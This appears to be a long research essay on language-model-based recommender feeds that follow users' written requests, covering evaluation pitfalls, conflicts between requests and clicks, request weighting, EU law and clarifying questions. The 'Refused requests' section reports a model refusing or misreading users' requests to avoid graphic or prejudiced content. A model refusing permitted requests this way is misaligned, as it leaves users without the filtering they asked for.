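When *SteerEval* tested a request for no films where the dog dies, the language-model scores changed the AUC by −0.0011, or about a twentieth of a place. With ten users, that is indistinguishable from no effect. The comparison left out tags that failed to move in the right direction, so this was not the worst result.

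The likely reason is that the model was given only each film's title and a short description, which seldom reveals the ending. To check, the researchers added a statement to every description about whether the tag applied. Requests to avoid a content warning then lowered the AUC by 0.1721 instead of 0.0168, and moved the tagged films down nearly nine places instead of less than one. For genres, which a model can often guess from a description, the drop in AUC grew from 0.0654 to 0.1504.

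The small model followed "does not want" much better when it had the relevant fact, but it still moved the films only about a third as far from a random order as a perfect response would have. Missing facts therefore explain much of the failure but not all of it.

This problem is probably worse on social media, where no language model can have been trained on text about a video posted this morning. If the caption is "wait for the end", a system that scores captions cannot detect whether the video contains an injury. A platform can run a model on each new video to record common concerns, but it can't record the answer to every question a user might raise.

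The system therefore needs to represent "unknown" as well as "yes" and "no". Hiding every medical video that the system has not checked might be right for someone with a phobia of needles, but it would be excessive for someone who simply finds videos of needles dull. If the system treats "unknown" as "no", it will show unchecked videos to both people, and the person with the phobia will be harmed more.

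### Refused requests

The researchers used 75 content warnings in the main test and set aside 53 others. For each of the 53, more than a quarter of the language model's responses to requests for more or for less contained a refusal or grossly misread the tag. This happened most often when the request was for more of something related to prejudice, graphic imagery or certain mental health topics, probably because of the model's safety training.

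It may be reasonable for a model to refuse to promote graphic violence. The training behind that refusal becomes a problem if it also interferes with requests to avoid graphic violence, because a person has to name the subject to exclude it. The published results do not show how many of the 53 tags failed on requests to avoid content.

Including the 53 tags hardly changed the average result for requests to avoid content warnings, which was −0.0169 with them and −0.0168 without. This may be because the main test added a fixed sentence to the profile instead of asking the language model to write one. This is a reason for developers to keep the user's own sentence even if a model also rewrites it. Otherwise a refusal message could replace the exclusion in the stored profile, and the user might not find out until the unwanted posts appeared.

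Platforms also reject some requests under their policies. According to Guo and colleagues, users of CLEAR, Meta's system for editing interests, see an error message when they enter an interest that the platform does not allow. They therefore know that the request will have no effect.

### Requests with no data or mechanism behind them

One Bonsai participant asked for "more users local to me" and for new accounts followed by people they already followed. Both requests were clear, but Bonsai had no data on account locations and could not suggest accounts from the participant's network. It built a feed anyway, which the participant found overwhelming because everything seemed to come from strangers. They were happier with a later feed about print media and zines. El Malki and colleagues conclude that future versions should explain the system's limits more clearly.

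Six of the 36 feeds in that study involved the user's own network, so such requests were not rare. People can type anything into a text box, and the system produces a ranking even when it does not carry out the request, so the request may appear to have worked. The last column below gives invented examples of what might happen.

| Request | What the system lacks | What it might do instead |
|---|---|---|
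| "More people local to me" | The location of accounts | Show posts that mention the user's city, including tourists' posts |
| "Half comedies, half documentaries" | A way to count items across the list | Put comic documentaries first, because each fits both halves |
| "Don't encourage me to watch more than two films a week" | A record of viewing and a rule for stopping | Recommend as many films as before |
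| "Less of what's popular right now" | Up-to-date popularity figures | Remove famous old films and keep this week's hits |

Carroll and colleagues leave requests like "half X, half Y" to future work. CTRL-Rec would need a quota for the whole list to carry them out, even with a more capable language model. Bonsai would need new data to carry out the request about local accounts, and a platform might have good privacy reasons not to collect it. If the platform doesn't collect the data, the correct response is to tell the user that the feed cannot do this.

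### How headline figures hide failures

Xu and colleagues tested the model that produces Shape Your Feed's request scores on 1,029 human-labelled examples. The model correctly judged whether a post matched a user's profile 95.8% of the time. Its recall was 74.7%, so it missed about a quarter of the matches.

Both figures can be true because matches were rare. The published percentages imply that only 87 of the 1,029 examples, or about 8.5%, were matches, and the results for all three models fit that total. A program that always answered "no match" would have been right about 91.5% of the time without carrying out any request. The counts below are also derived from the percentages.

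| Method | Accuracy | Matches found, of 87 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "no match" | 91.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B without special training | 87.0% | 43 | 90 |
| Llama 3 70B without special training | 94.6% | 43 | 12 |
| Llama 3 8B trained for Shape Your Feed | 95.8% | 65 | 21 |

Judged by accuracy, the untrained small model is worse than doing nothing, even though it found half the matches. The larger model and the trained small model have almost the same accuracy, although the trained one found 22 more matches. Training made a large difference that accuracy barely reflects. The paper's abstract reports an even higher accuracy, 98.85%, but that figure comes from examples that language models labelled through the same process that produced the initial training labels.

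In Meta's live test, the full system reduced dislikes by 2.74% and post dismissals by 1.70%. Among users who received the new feedback options without the ranking changes, dislikes fell by 0.13%, which was not statistically significant. Better feedback options therefore did little unless the system also acted on the feedback. The full system's effect was real but modest, perhaps partly because many people in the test gave it no instructions.

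Figures for matching posts can also leave out suitable posts that the system missed. On Instagram, a separate model analyzed videos that CLEAR had counted as matching a declared interest and rated 87.2% of these impressions as on topic. Guo and colleagues validated the model's ratings against human labels, and the model used the videos themselves, so it did not depend on misleading captions. But the sample included only these videos, so the figure does not measure how many suitable videos CLEAR overlooked.

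Extending the filter to similar content made removed interests 21.8% less likely to reappear after a week and 24.0% less likely after four weeks. The published results do not give the original rate, so a user who removed an interest can't tell how likely it is to come back, which is what they would most want to know. If 50% of removed interests originally reappeared within four weeks, 38% still would with the extended filter, but if only 5% did, the figure would fall to 3.8%.

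Measures that compare pairs of items can miss failures too. Bian and colleagues trained a ranker on pairs of documents, and the share of pairs it ordered correctly rose from 52.3% to 56.6%. But the correct document's average position fell from 4th to 92nd, where few users would look. *SteerEval*'s AUC counts changes near the bottom of the list as much as changes near the top, so it could improve without any unwanted film leaving the first ten. For an exclusion, it is more useful to count the unwanted items left in the positions people look at.

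For Bonsai's relevance check, annotators rated posts from feeds that the researchers had chosen at random. They rated 26% of the posts perfectly relevant and 44% relevant, which together give the headline figure of 70% relevant or better. An eighth annotator largely agreed with the original judgements.

Some of the 16% of posts that annotators rated not relevant may have been included by design. Bonsai scored each post from 0 to 10 and removed only those that scored zero, so posts that the prompt did not cover could stay as filler. The 7% that should have been excluded are harder to justify, because they went against something the user had written.

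### Testing words and intent separately

Bonsai's annotators saw only the written prompts, so their ratings could not measure intent. A test of both words and intent needs two sets of labels, one from people who see only the request and one from the person who wrote it. Suppose a user asks for no mention of the United States, and 20 of 100 test posts mention it. The user wants 12 of these removed, mostly posts about politics and celebrities, but wants to keep eight from friends and colleagues. The system removes 15 posts, including six that the user wanted to keep and nine that the user did not.

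The system has carried out 75% of the request as worded. If the developer improves it to remove all 20 posts, that figure rises to 100%. This removes three more unwanted posts, but also two more that the user wanted. A test based only on the wording would record a complete success, even though the user has now lost all eight posts from friends and colleagues.

The following procedure keeps the two kinds of error apart.

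1. **Ask users for a request and for labels.** Each person writes a request in their own words and sorts about 100 posts into "show" and "hide" before seeing any results. The set should include plenty of posts that the request affects, because a random sample may contain almost none. Ask them to sort the posts again at the end, and record any changes of mind.

2. **Ask other people to label the posts from the words alone.** At least three people who know nothing about the user sort the same posts according to the request. If they disagree about a post, the request is unclear on that point, and the post belongs in a separate count.

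3. **Rank the same posts with and without the request.** Test "more" and "less" of the same subject. Also try adding an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the user's favourite colour, to see how much the ranking moves when it should not move at all.

4. **Compare the result with both sets of labels.** Report the number of errors of each kind, and include the score for a system that ignores the request.

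| The words imply | The user wants | The system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide | Hide | Shows the post | A clear request that the system did not carry out |
| Hide | Show | Hides the post | Faithful to the words but not the intent |
| Hide | Show | Shows the post | A good outcome, perhaps by accident |
| Show | Hide | Shows the post | The request left out something the user wanted |

5. **Look for the cause of each clear failure.** Add the missing fact to the post's description and rank the posts again. If the error disappears, the system lacked information. Next, remove the exclusion from the request. If fewer unwanted posts appear without it, the mention itself was attracting them. Check the stored profile for refusals or lost conditions, and check whether the system has the data and the mechanism that the request needs.

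6. **Repeat the test on the live feed.** A fixed set of posts cannot reveal whether retrieval finds suitable new ones. Show users a sample of what the system removed as well as what it kept. For strict exclusions, use a large sample. If the system correctly hides all 100 posts that it should hide, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, which may be too high for someone trying to avoid images of self-harm.

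## When a user's instructions and behaviour disagree

Someone asks a video app for long, thoughtful history videos and then spends the evening watching celebrity gossip clips. The app has plenty of history videos and can identify them, but it still has to decide how much weight to give the request when the person's behaviour conflicts with it.

### What the clicks could mean

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Sensible response |
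|---|---|---|
| The request was an aspiration that the person was too tired to act on | They save history videos for later, or watch them at weekends | Keep offering history, perhaps at other times |
| The clicks were impulsive | They stop when something interrupts them, and later regret the evening | Hold to the request |
| The person changed their mind | They search for gossip or follow gossip accounts | Drop the request |
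| The app misunderstood the request | They skip the history videos on offer and search for different ones | Reinterpret the request |

The clicks may also be weak evidence of what the person wants. If the app offered one dull history video among 40 gossip clips, the person had little choice.

Evidence can distinguish between two explanations only if they predict different behaviour. Suppose the app suggests a break, and 60% of people who are watching on impulse stop, but only 20% of those who have come to prefer gossip do. If this person stops, the odds of impulse over a change of mind triple. Watching ten more clips on autoplay would barely shift those odds, because both kinds of person would do it. Platforms collect far more evidence like the autoplay viewing than evidence that separates the two explanations.

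### A model of the impulsive and the considered self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model the impulsive explanation mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare the user to a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes the host will take it away.

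The model splits a user into an impulsive self and a considered self. Each item has a probability *p*, called "moreishness", of appealing to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes on to the next item without thinking about leaving. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to leave. It gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability *q*, called "span". Each item also takes time the user could have spent on something else, which is worth *W*.

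The expected number of items in a visit is

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the expected net value to the considered self is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the visit the user wants, and the second covers the extra items they watch only because one clip leads to another. If S would be negative, the considered self does not open the app.

The history fan example assumes that W is 1 and *q* is 0.8 for everything, with invented values of v = 3 and p = 0.1 for a history video and v = 1.5 and p = 0.9 for a gossip clip. In the model, a mixed feed behaves like the average of its contents.

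| Share of gossip in the feed | Items watched per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.1 | 9.9 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| 85% | 8.5 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 (the user stops visiting) |

A platform that maximised viewing would show about 85% gossip, and the user would get almost nothing from the visit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that, among feeds that differ only in moreishness, the one that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero, and that any more moreish feed makes them quit "cold turkey".

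The platform could not detect the problem from viewing figures alone. If it instead showed only history and found videos that held the user's interest longer, raising *q* to about 0.88, visits would also last 8.5 items, but their net value would be nearly 17.

According to the paper's main theorem, if the content that maximises engagement is worse for the user than other available content, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and less value per item. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. If nothing on the platform is very moreish and everything has about the same value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare.

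This result holds even though the platform in the model aims only to improve its users' welfare, because it can observe only their engagement. It could learn more by asking people how long they had meant to stay, or by watching what happens when it changes the design. For example, if autoplay increases viewing of gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish.

The model shows why viewing time cannot settle the history fan's case, but it does not prove that the request should take priority, because it assumes that the considered self's preferences are the real ones and does not include written requests. People can type on impulse too, as when someone bans all news after one upsetting headline, so a request does not always express the considered self's preferences, though it seems natural to assume that it does.

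### What Twitter users said about their feeds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether engagement ranking shows people what they say they want. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then saw all these tweets in random order and, for each one, said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

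The results below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers normally vary.

| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with the latest tweets |
|---|---|
| User wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| The same, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| The same, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
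| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |

The preference for the algorithm's choices was tiny. If the answers followed a bell curve, users would rate a random tweet from the algorithm above a random recent one about 52% of the time, and only about 45% of the time for political tweets. Yet in Twitter's internal experiments, people had spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. An engineer who looked only at usage would have concluded that the algorithm was a clear improvement.

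The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the platform, now X, has since replaced much of its ranking code. The participants judged tweets they were shown, which is easier than describing in advance what they would like. The study is good evidence that engagement is an unreliable guide to stated preferences, but it did not test whether written requests are more reliable.

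### The case for letting the request govern

Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) make a moral argument in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* that contrasts revealed preferences with "considered preferences", the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. Feeds seldom provide these conditions. People who dislike online outrage still respond to it, perhaps because they underestimate how much it harms them over time or because the feed offers them nothing better.

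Their second argument concerns what they call attentional agency, a person's ability to direct attention deliberately and for reasons. A feed that learns from pauses and taps weakens this ability, because the person can correct the feed only by behaving differently for weeks. With a language model, the person can explain what they want, much as they would brief a new assistant, and the model can apply the instructions at once. People can also want things that clicks can't express, such as a public debate that works well for everyone.

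Lazar and colleagues propose personal agents that search the web for the user and do not need records of behaviour to rank what they find. This would be a bigger change than adding a text box to Facebook.

The case is most convincing for firm exclusions. Suppose someone who has given up gambling asks for no betting posts, then taps on one that slips through. If the system treats the tap as renewed interest, it will show more betting posts to a person who asked for protection from that impulse. Lazar and colleagues suggest that a system could treat some preferences as near-absolute constraints and others as much softer.

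### The case for keeping behaviour in the mix

A user who asks for history videos hasn't said which of ten thousand to show, or what to do about the cooking, football and friends' holiday photos that may make up most of the feed. The system can use past behaviour to decide both. In the TEARS experiments, a mixture of text and ratings predicted people's choices better than either did alone.

People also value feeds that take no effort to use. Participants in the Bonsai study found building feeds took more effort than they were used to, and El Malki and colleagues concluded that participants' feedback supported combining intentional feeds with engagement-based ones. Lazar and colleagues concede that there is "no easy solution" to the burden on users, beyond designing interfaces that balance input with effortless browsing.

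Behavioural data can also help users when their requests go out of date. A system that could not learn from clicks would keep recommending history to someone who had asked for it but since lost interest.

These arguments are strong when the request leaves something open, but weaker when the user has made a clear choice. The system could follow the request when deciding how much history to show, and use behaviour to choose between a series on the Roman army and one on medieval cooking. This would remove much of the conflict.

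### The case for letting the user set the weight

When someone asks for less gossip but keeps watching it, they may know whether they have changed their mind, but the platform can only guess. People also differ in how much they want their past behaviour to count. Letting each user set how much weight their request gets relative to their behaviour accounts for both, and shows them a trade-off that is otherwise hidden.

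Some evidence suggests that direct control matters to people. In an experiment with 161 participants, *Negotiating the Shared Agency between Humans & AI in the Recommender System* (2024) found that explaining how a recommender works did not by itself give people a sense of agency, and could make them feel less powerful. Combining the explanation with controls increased their sense of agency, especially when the controls directly influenced the outcome.

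However, most people never open their settings, so the platform's default would still apply to them. Those who do set the weight may also change it under the same impulses it is meant to manage. A user who sets it high on Sunday morning can lower it at midnight on Tuesday while watching gossip clips. A platform could apply increases immediately but delay reductions until the next day, much as some gambling sites delay increases to customers' deposit limits. The delay would suit users who want help with self-control but annoy those who have changed their minds.

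### Do people build their own echo chambers?

A common worry about following users' requests is that people will ask for content they agree with. Milli and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on this. For each user, they built a "stated preference" timeline of the ten tweets the user most wanted to see, out of roughly 20 the user had judged. These timelines contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's.

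But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents. Hostility fell because fewer tweets attacked the user's own side, while the share attacking the other side stayed about the same.

The pool of tweets was small, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of it. Users might welcome civil posts from opponents if the pool held more of them. The stated preference timeline and the algorithm's also did not differ significantly in how their tweets made readers feel about either side. Milli and colleagues cite a study of Facebook in which ranking by stated preferences had the opposite effect for race and religion, reducing people's exposure to their own group.

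Lazar and colleagues reply that people can already shut themselves in a bubble and most do not, and that users can ask an agent for diversity just as they ask for anything else. The first point concerns feeds that people did not write themselves, so it may not hold when they do. The second is true, but it helps only users who ask for diversity.

Changing how ties are broken may help more. Users answered only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", so many tweets tied. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, instead of at random, hostility fell sharply and users saw no more of their own side than in the other timelines. A platform could do the same with written requests, since many posts fit a request about equally well. The evidence so far supports some concern about what people would see, but it does not show that following their requests would change their political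 attitudes.

### How long an instruction should last

The history fan's request may have been a month old by the time they watched the gossip clips. Threads avoids such conflicts by ending every request after three days. Meta's examples are a user who wants more posts during a live basketball game and one who wants fewer posts about a television show they haven't caught up on. Three days seems about right for the game, but it may be too short for the show.

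Trattner (2026), who studies news recommenders, argues for longer-lasting instructions in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* One hypothetical reader in the article spends two weeks reading about a serious illness while a friend is having tests. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing stories about the illness because the reader paid it so much attention. Trattner believes a person's behaviour last month should not outweigh what they deliberately ask for today.

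Trattner distinguishes between showing a topic less often, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice. A pause should not end early just because the person reads one related article, but "show less" can adapt to later behaviour if users know that it will. The scope also needs to be clear. Someone who asks for fewer disaster videos may still want the local newspaper they follow, and should still be able to find its disaster coverage by searching.

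Many systems treat an instruction as one more signal, so later clicks can gradually cancel it. Suppose an instruction to avoid gossip counts as much as 20 clicks. Someone who watches five gossip clips a day would cancel it in four days without deciding to. When Facebook launched its "Show less" button in 2022, it said the button would "temporarily" lower a post's ranking score, International Business Times reported. Meta's more recent CLEAR system instead keeps a user's edits to their list of interests until the user changes them, which is closer to what Trattner wants.

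Clicks can also extend the effect of a request. Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* quotes an explanation that engaging with lots of the requested posts "should teach the main algo" to keep showing them. A request to see less of something can't be extended this way, because a user who sees no posts about a show for three days has nothing to click on, and the old predictions are still there when the request expires. To treat both kinds of request equally, a platform would need to make requests for less last longer.

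### Why a platform may set the request weight low

In October 2026, Facebook began accepting feedback in users' own words and promised that recommendations would "update in real time", Hutchinson reports. According to Trattner, Meta also explained that it combines these instructions with existing signals. Both statements could be true if the instructions had any weight above zero, because the first is about how quickly the feed changes and the second doesn't specify how much the instructions count.

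Platforms that sell advertising have a reason to give users' instructions little weight, because they earn more when people see more posts. El Malki and colleagues collect figures on how chronological feeds affect use. By November 2021, users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day than others. When Meta tried partly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Following users' instructions need not reduce use as much as abandoning engagement ranking altogether, but small changes matter too. PPC Land reports that better recommendations increased time spent by 5% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram in the second quarter of 2025.

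A company can end up giving users' requests a low weight without intending to ignore them. Suppose it runs an A/B test with the request weighted at 20% in one version of the feed and 50% in the other. If people spend 2% less time on the 50% version, and the company judges its tests by time spent, it will choose the 20% version. Each later test could lower the weight again. A company might also choose a low weight for a good reason, such as limiting the damage when its system misreads requests.

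Platforms also have commercial reasons to honour requests. In the Kleinberg model, a feed that pushes engagement too far eventually loses the user. EMARKETER's *Instagram's Your Algorithm gives users more feed control, raising stakes for advertisers* expects average daily use of Instagram to stay at 17 minutes through 2027, and suggests that more relevant content could help increase it. It also warns that the control may do little to increase use if users think it barely affects their feed.

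A control that makes users feel they have influence without giving them much could be called "user agency theatre", by analogy with security theatre, which makes people feel safer without protecting them. Hutchinson called Instagram's topic control a likely "PR win" and predicted that people would not use it. Vague promises add to the suspicion, such as Meta's statement that the system "will attempt to demote similar content" after a user blocks an author's posts from their Instagram recommendations. None of this shows that the controls are theatre, and in Meta's own experiments, described earlier, declared interests and removals had real effects. The reports of those experiments do not cover how well an instruction works when the user's clicks contradict it.

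### What an outsider could measure

An outsider cannot see the request weight but can measure how many clicks on gossip it takes to cancel out a request for less of it. A researcher could create test accounts with the same viewing history, ask for less gossip on half of them, and then have every account watch the same ten gossip clips. The invented results below give the share of gossip in the feed.

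| Stage | Accounts with no request | Accounts with the request | Reduction due to the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ten clips | 40% | 30% | 25% |
| After the ten clips | 50% | 38% | 24% |

The request kept nearly all of its effect after the clips, because gossip rose on the accounts without the request as well as on those with it. A researcher who looked only at the accounts with the request, where gossip rose from 30% to 38%, might conclude that the clips had almost undone it. If the last row had been 50% and 49%, the reduction would have shrunk to 2%, and ten clicks would have nearly cancelled the written instruction. Repeating the test with one, five and 50 clips would show how quickly the request's effect fades.

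The researcher could run the same accounts for longer to answer questions that Trattner raises, such as whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date and whether "show less" reduces how often it appears, compared with a suitable baseline. The researcher should also recruit volunteers, because simulated users got much better results from YouTube's "Not interested" button than real users did. Trattner cautions that passing such tests would show only that a control works as described, not that it reduces polarisation or improves anyone's mental health.

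Outsiders could learn more with the platforms' cooperation. *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* argues that the law should require platforms to offer controls and to respect them. It cites a model law from the Knight-Georgetown Institute that includes public "holdout" testing, in which a platform keeps some users on an unchanged system so that outsiders can evaluate the effects of its changes. A useful version for written requests would give the requests several different weights and publish how satisfied users were at each weight and how long they stayed.

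### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to regulating these controls. Trattner explains that Article 27 requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways to order a feed, users must be able to choose one directly and change their choice. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, the automated analysis of a person's data to predict things such as their interests.

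Neither Article 27 nor Article 38 sets a minimum weight for a user's written request. A platform could comply with Article 27 by explaining that it combines instructions with other signals. The version without profiling required by Article 38 would stop the history fan's gossip clicks from shaping the feed, but it would not have to include any history content.

Courts have begun to consider whether platforms must preserve a user's choice. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop switching Dutch Facebook and Instagram users back to a profiled feed after they had chosen a different one. Meta said it would appeal. The case concerned a choice between whole feeds, but its reasoning might also apply to an instruction that stops taking effect without notice.

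The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend complete and permanent feed resets, and feedback controls with swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission considers them when assessing whether platforms are meeting their duties to protect minors. Trattner would extend the principle of lasting effects to adults, and sees an opportunity in the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer-protection law the Commission is still preparing. Under Trattner's proposal, an explicit pause or removal would stay in force for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changed it. Users could also suspend a single inferred interest without losing the rest, and platforms would have to explain how they fill the space it leaves.

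## Asking, restating and previewing before acting

In the climate example, "nothing depressing" leaves it unclear whether the system should hide post D, about the country set to miss its climate target. The user could settle this in seconds. The system could ask them a question, restate the request, preview its effects, offer example posts to accept or reject, or attach a reason to each recommendation. Each method reveals only some errors, and all of them take time that users would rather spend on the feed.

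### What each check can catch

| Check | In the climate example | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | "Hide all bad news about the climate, or only upsetting footage?" | An ambiguity the system has detected | Anything outside the question, such as how long the request should last |
| Restatement | "More climate policy and no bad news, until you change this" | A wrong scope or duration, or an added assumption | A ranking that does not match the words |
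| Preview | The posts that would rise, fall or disappear | Misreadings and failures that affect today's posts | Problems that arise only with later posts |
| Example posts | Post D with "Keep" and "Hide" buttons | Misread tastes that are hard to put into words | A wrong guess about why the user chose "Hide" |
| Reason on each recommendation | "Shown because you asked for climate policy" | A post shown for the wrong reason | Posts the system wrongly hid |

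A restatement helps only if it is more specific than the request. "You'd like to avoid depressing posts" repeats the ambiguous word "depressing", so the user would agree with it however the system had interpreted it. A useful restatement states the scope, the duration and any exceptions. The Bonsai participant who wanted no mention of the United States would probably have objected to "Hide every post that mentions the US, including posts by your friends".

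Even a precise restatement shows only how the system interpreted the request. If one component writes the restatement and another ranks the posts, the restatement can be correct even when the ranking is wrong. In *SteerEval*, anyone checking the profiles that ruled out films where the dog dies would have approved them, yet the ranking hardly changed. A preview avoids this problem because it shows results from the new ranking.

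The preview has to include the posts that would disappear. If it shows only the new top ten, a user who wanted post D cannot notice that it is gone. The preview should also favour posts whose place in the feed depends on how the request is read, so D is a better choice than the football clip, which stays in the feed on either reading. But a preview covers only the posts available that day, so someone who bans football in January will not see July's World Cup final in it.

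Example posts suit people who recognise what they like but can't describe it. But a rejection can be as ambiguous as a "Not interested" click, because someone who hides post D may find it gloomy, dull or unfair. Showing a reason with each recommendation helps users correct the request that led to an unwanted post, but users won't see the reasons for posts the system has hidden. A separate list of hidden posts, with a reason for each, would help users willing to open it.

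### When a question is worth its cost

Asking makes sense when it would annoy the user less than the errors it is likely to prevent. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that the user wants to see post D, and that wrongly showing it causes 3 units of annoyance, wrongly hiding it causes 1, and asking a question causes 0.5. The expected annoyance is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for showing D and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for hiding it, so asking is the best choice, at 0.5. If the chance is 0.9, the expected annoyance is only 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 for showing D, compared with 0.9 for hiding it and 0.5 for asking, so the system should show it without asking.

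If *p* is the probability that the user wants D, the expected loss is 3(1 − *p*) for showing it, *p* for hiding it and 0.5 for asking. Asking is the best choice when *p* is between 0.5 and about 0.83. It reduces the expected loss most at *p* = 0.75, where showing and hiding are equally bad. At *p* = 0.5, where the system is least certain what the user wants, asking is no better than hiding D, since both have an expected loss of 0.5.

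The calculation assumes that the system understands the answer. If it gets one answer in ten backwards, the expected loss from asking at *p* = 0.6 rises by 0.1 × (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.18, to 0.68. Hiding D without asking then has a lower expected loss. A poor question can therefore be worse than none. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) cite similar findings from research on web search, where good clarifying questions improved people's searches and poor ones hindered them.

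One answer can also apply to many posts. If ten posts like D are coming, showing them all at *p* = 0.9 has an expected cost of 3, so asking one question becomes worthwhile. The actual cost would be lower, because a user who disliked the first post could say so. If the ten posts were hidden, nothing would prompt the user to object, so asking is especially useful before a lasting exclusion.

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) applies a similar principle to dialogue, training a system to ask only when the answer will change the result. To apply the full calculation to a feed, a developer could estimate *p* from how earlier users answered the same question. The penalties are harder to estimate because they differ so much between people. For someone who finds climate news frightening, the penalty for showing D wrongly might be 30, and asking would be worthwhile even at *p* = 0.9.

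### Interviews that help people describe a feed

Questions can also help people who have only a rough idea of what they want. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, introduced generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which a language model interviews someone and then predicts their decisions. They tested it with 388 participants on three tasks: recommending articles, judging when it is ethical to steal bread, and deciding which email addresses a form should accept. GPT-4 interviewed some participants for five minutes, using yes-or-no questions, open-ended questions or invented examples for them to judge. Other participants wrote a description of their preferences or, in the article task, labelled real articles.

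GATE predicted people's decisions better than their own written descriptions did in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when the measure also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions in all three tasks, though not always by a statistically significant margin. In the article task, GATE also did better than labelling. One participant showed why examples can help by writing that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepting one ending in ".edu".

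Later work trained models to ask better questions instead of relying on a prompt. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) start with a complete user profile, generate questions whose answers it contains, and remove those answers one by one. The model then learns to ask the questions that would restore the missing information.

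*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that interviews improve a feed. In the study, 400 participants described a feed they would like, then were randomly assigned to one of two ways of improving the description. One group answered a language model's questions about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities they wanted in posts. The other group wrote a second description after reading advice to consider similar points. Each participant then compared feeds of Bluesky posts built from their first and second descriptions.

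| How people made the second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Writing with advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds and 50% of those in the feeds from their first descriptions. The share they disliked fell from 28% to 22%. Written advice did not significantly change overall preference or post ratings. Many of the interview's successes came from asking about simple details missing from the first description. One participant had asked for news about "my community", and the interviewer asked which city or region that meant. Another had asked for sports news without naming any sports, and their first feed was mostly about soccer. When the interviewer asked which leagues they followed, they named three American leagues and a mixed martial arts competition.

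More detail did not always help, and some participants found the interview feeds repetitive. One who had asked for *Star Wars* posts got fewer of them after the interview, along with posts that seemed unrelated. Popowski and colleagues explain that when few posts match the main preference, the additional preferences can dilute it. The interviewer had no information about which posts were available, so it could encourage people to ask for posts that did not exist. The system chose from at most 20,000 posts, and a larger pool would probably reduce this problem.

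An interviewer may also influence what people ask for. *News Nutritionist* (2026), a Princeton thesis, tested a chatbot that helped ten young adults build news feeds over a week. It found a trade-off between reducing the effort of building a feed and avoiding leading people's decisions. By contrast, Li and colleagues found no sign that GATE's questions had shifted people's later judgements. Their study was much larger, but participants spent only five minutes with the model and did not use a feed afterwards.

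### Whether models ask at the right time

In these interviews, the system always asks questions, but a system that handles ordinary requests also has to decide when to ask. The study by Su and Cardie showed that models seldom ask by default, even when they can identify ambiguity. But most of the models in that study labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, so a system that asked whenever its model labelled a question ambiguous would often interrupt people unnecessarily.

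Simply telling a model to ask does not solve this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They instead trained a model with a reward based on how much the user's reply helps:

gain = log P(correct answer | request, reply) − log P(correct answer | request)

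In the climate example, if the model asks "Could you tell me more?", the user might reply "just nothing too heavy", which leaves the chance of the right reading at 0.6, so the question earns no reward. Asking whether a story about a missed climate target is too depressing might raise the chance to 0.95, for a reward of about 0.46. A separate part of the reward teaches the model when to ask.

The largest tests of when agents ask involve programming and other computer tasks. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed, obscured or contradicted several necessary details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Agents could get these details by asking a simulated human the right questions. Four leading models of early 2026 succeeded on 75–89% of tasks within three attempts when given all the details from the start, but on only 4–24% when they had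 to decide what to ask. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 61% of the missing or unclear details, and 54% of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.3-Codex's questions were about as relevant but covered only 14%.

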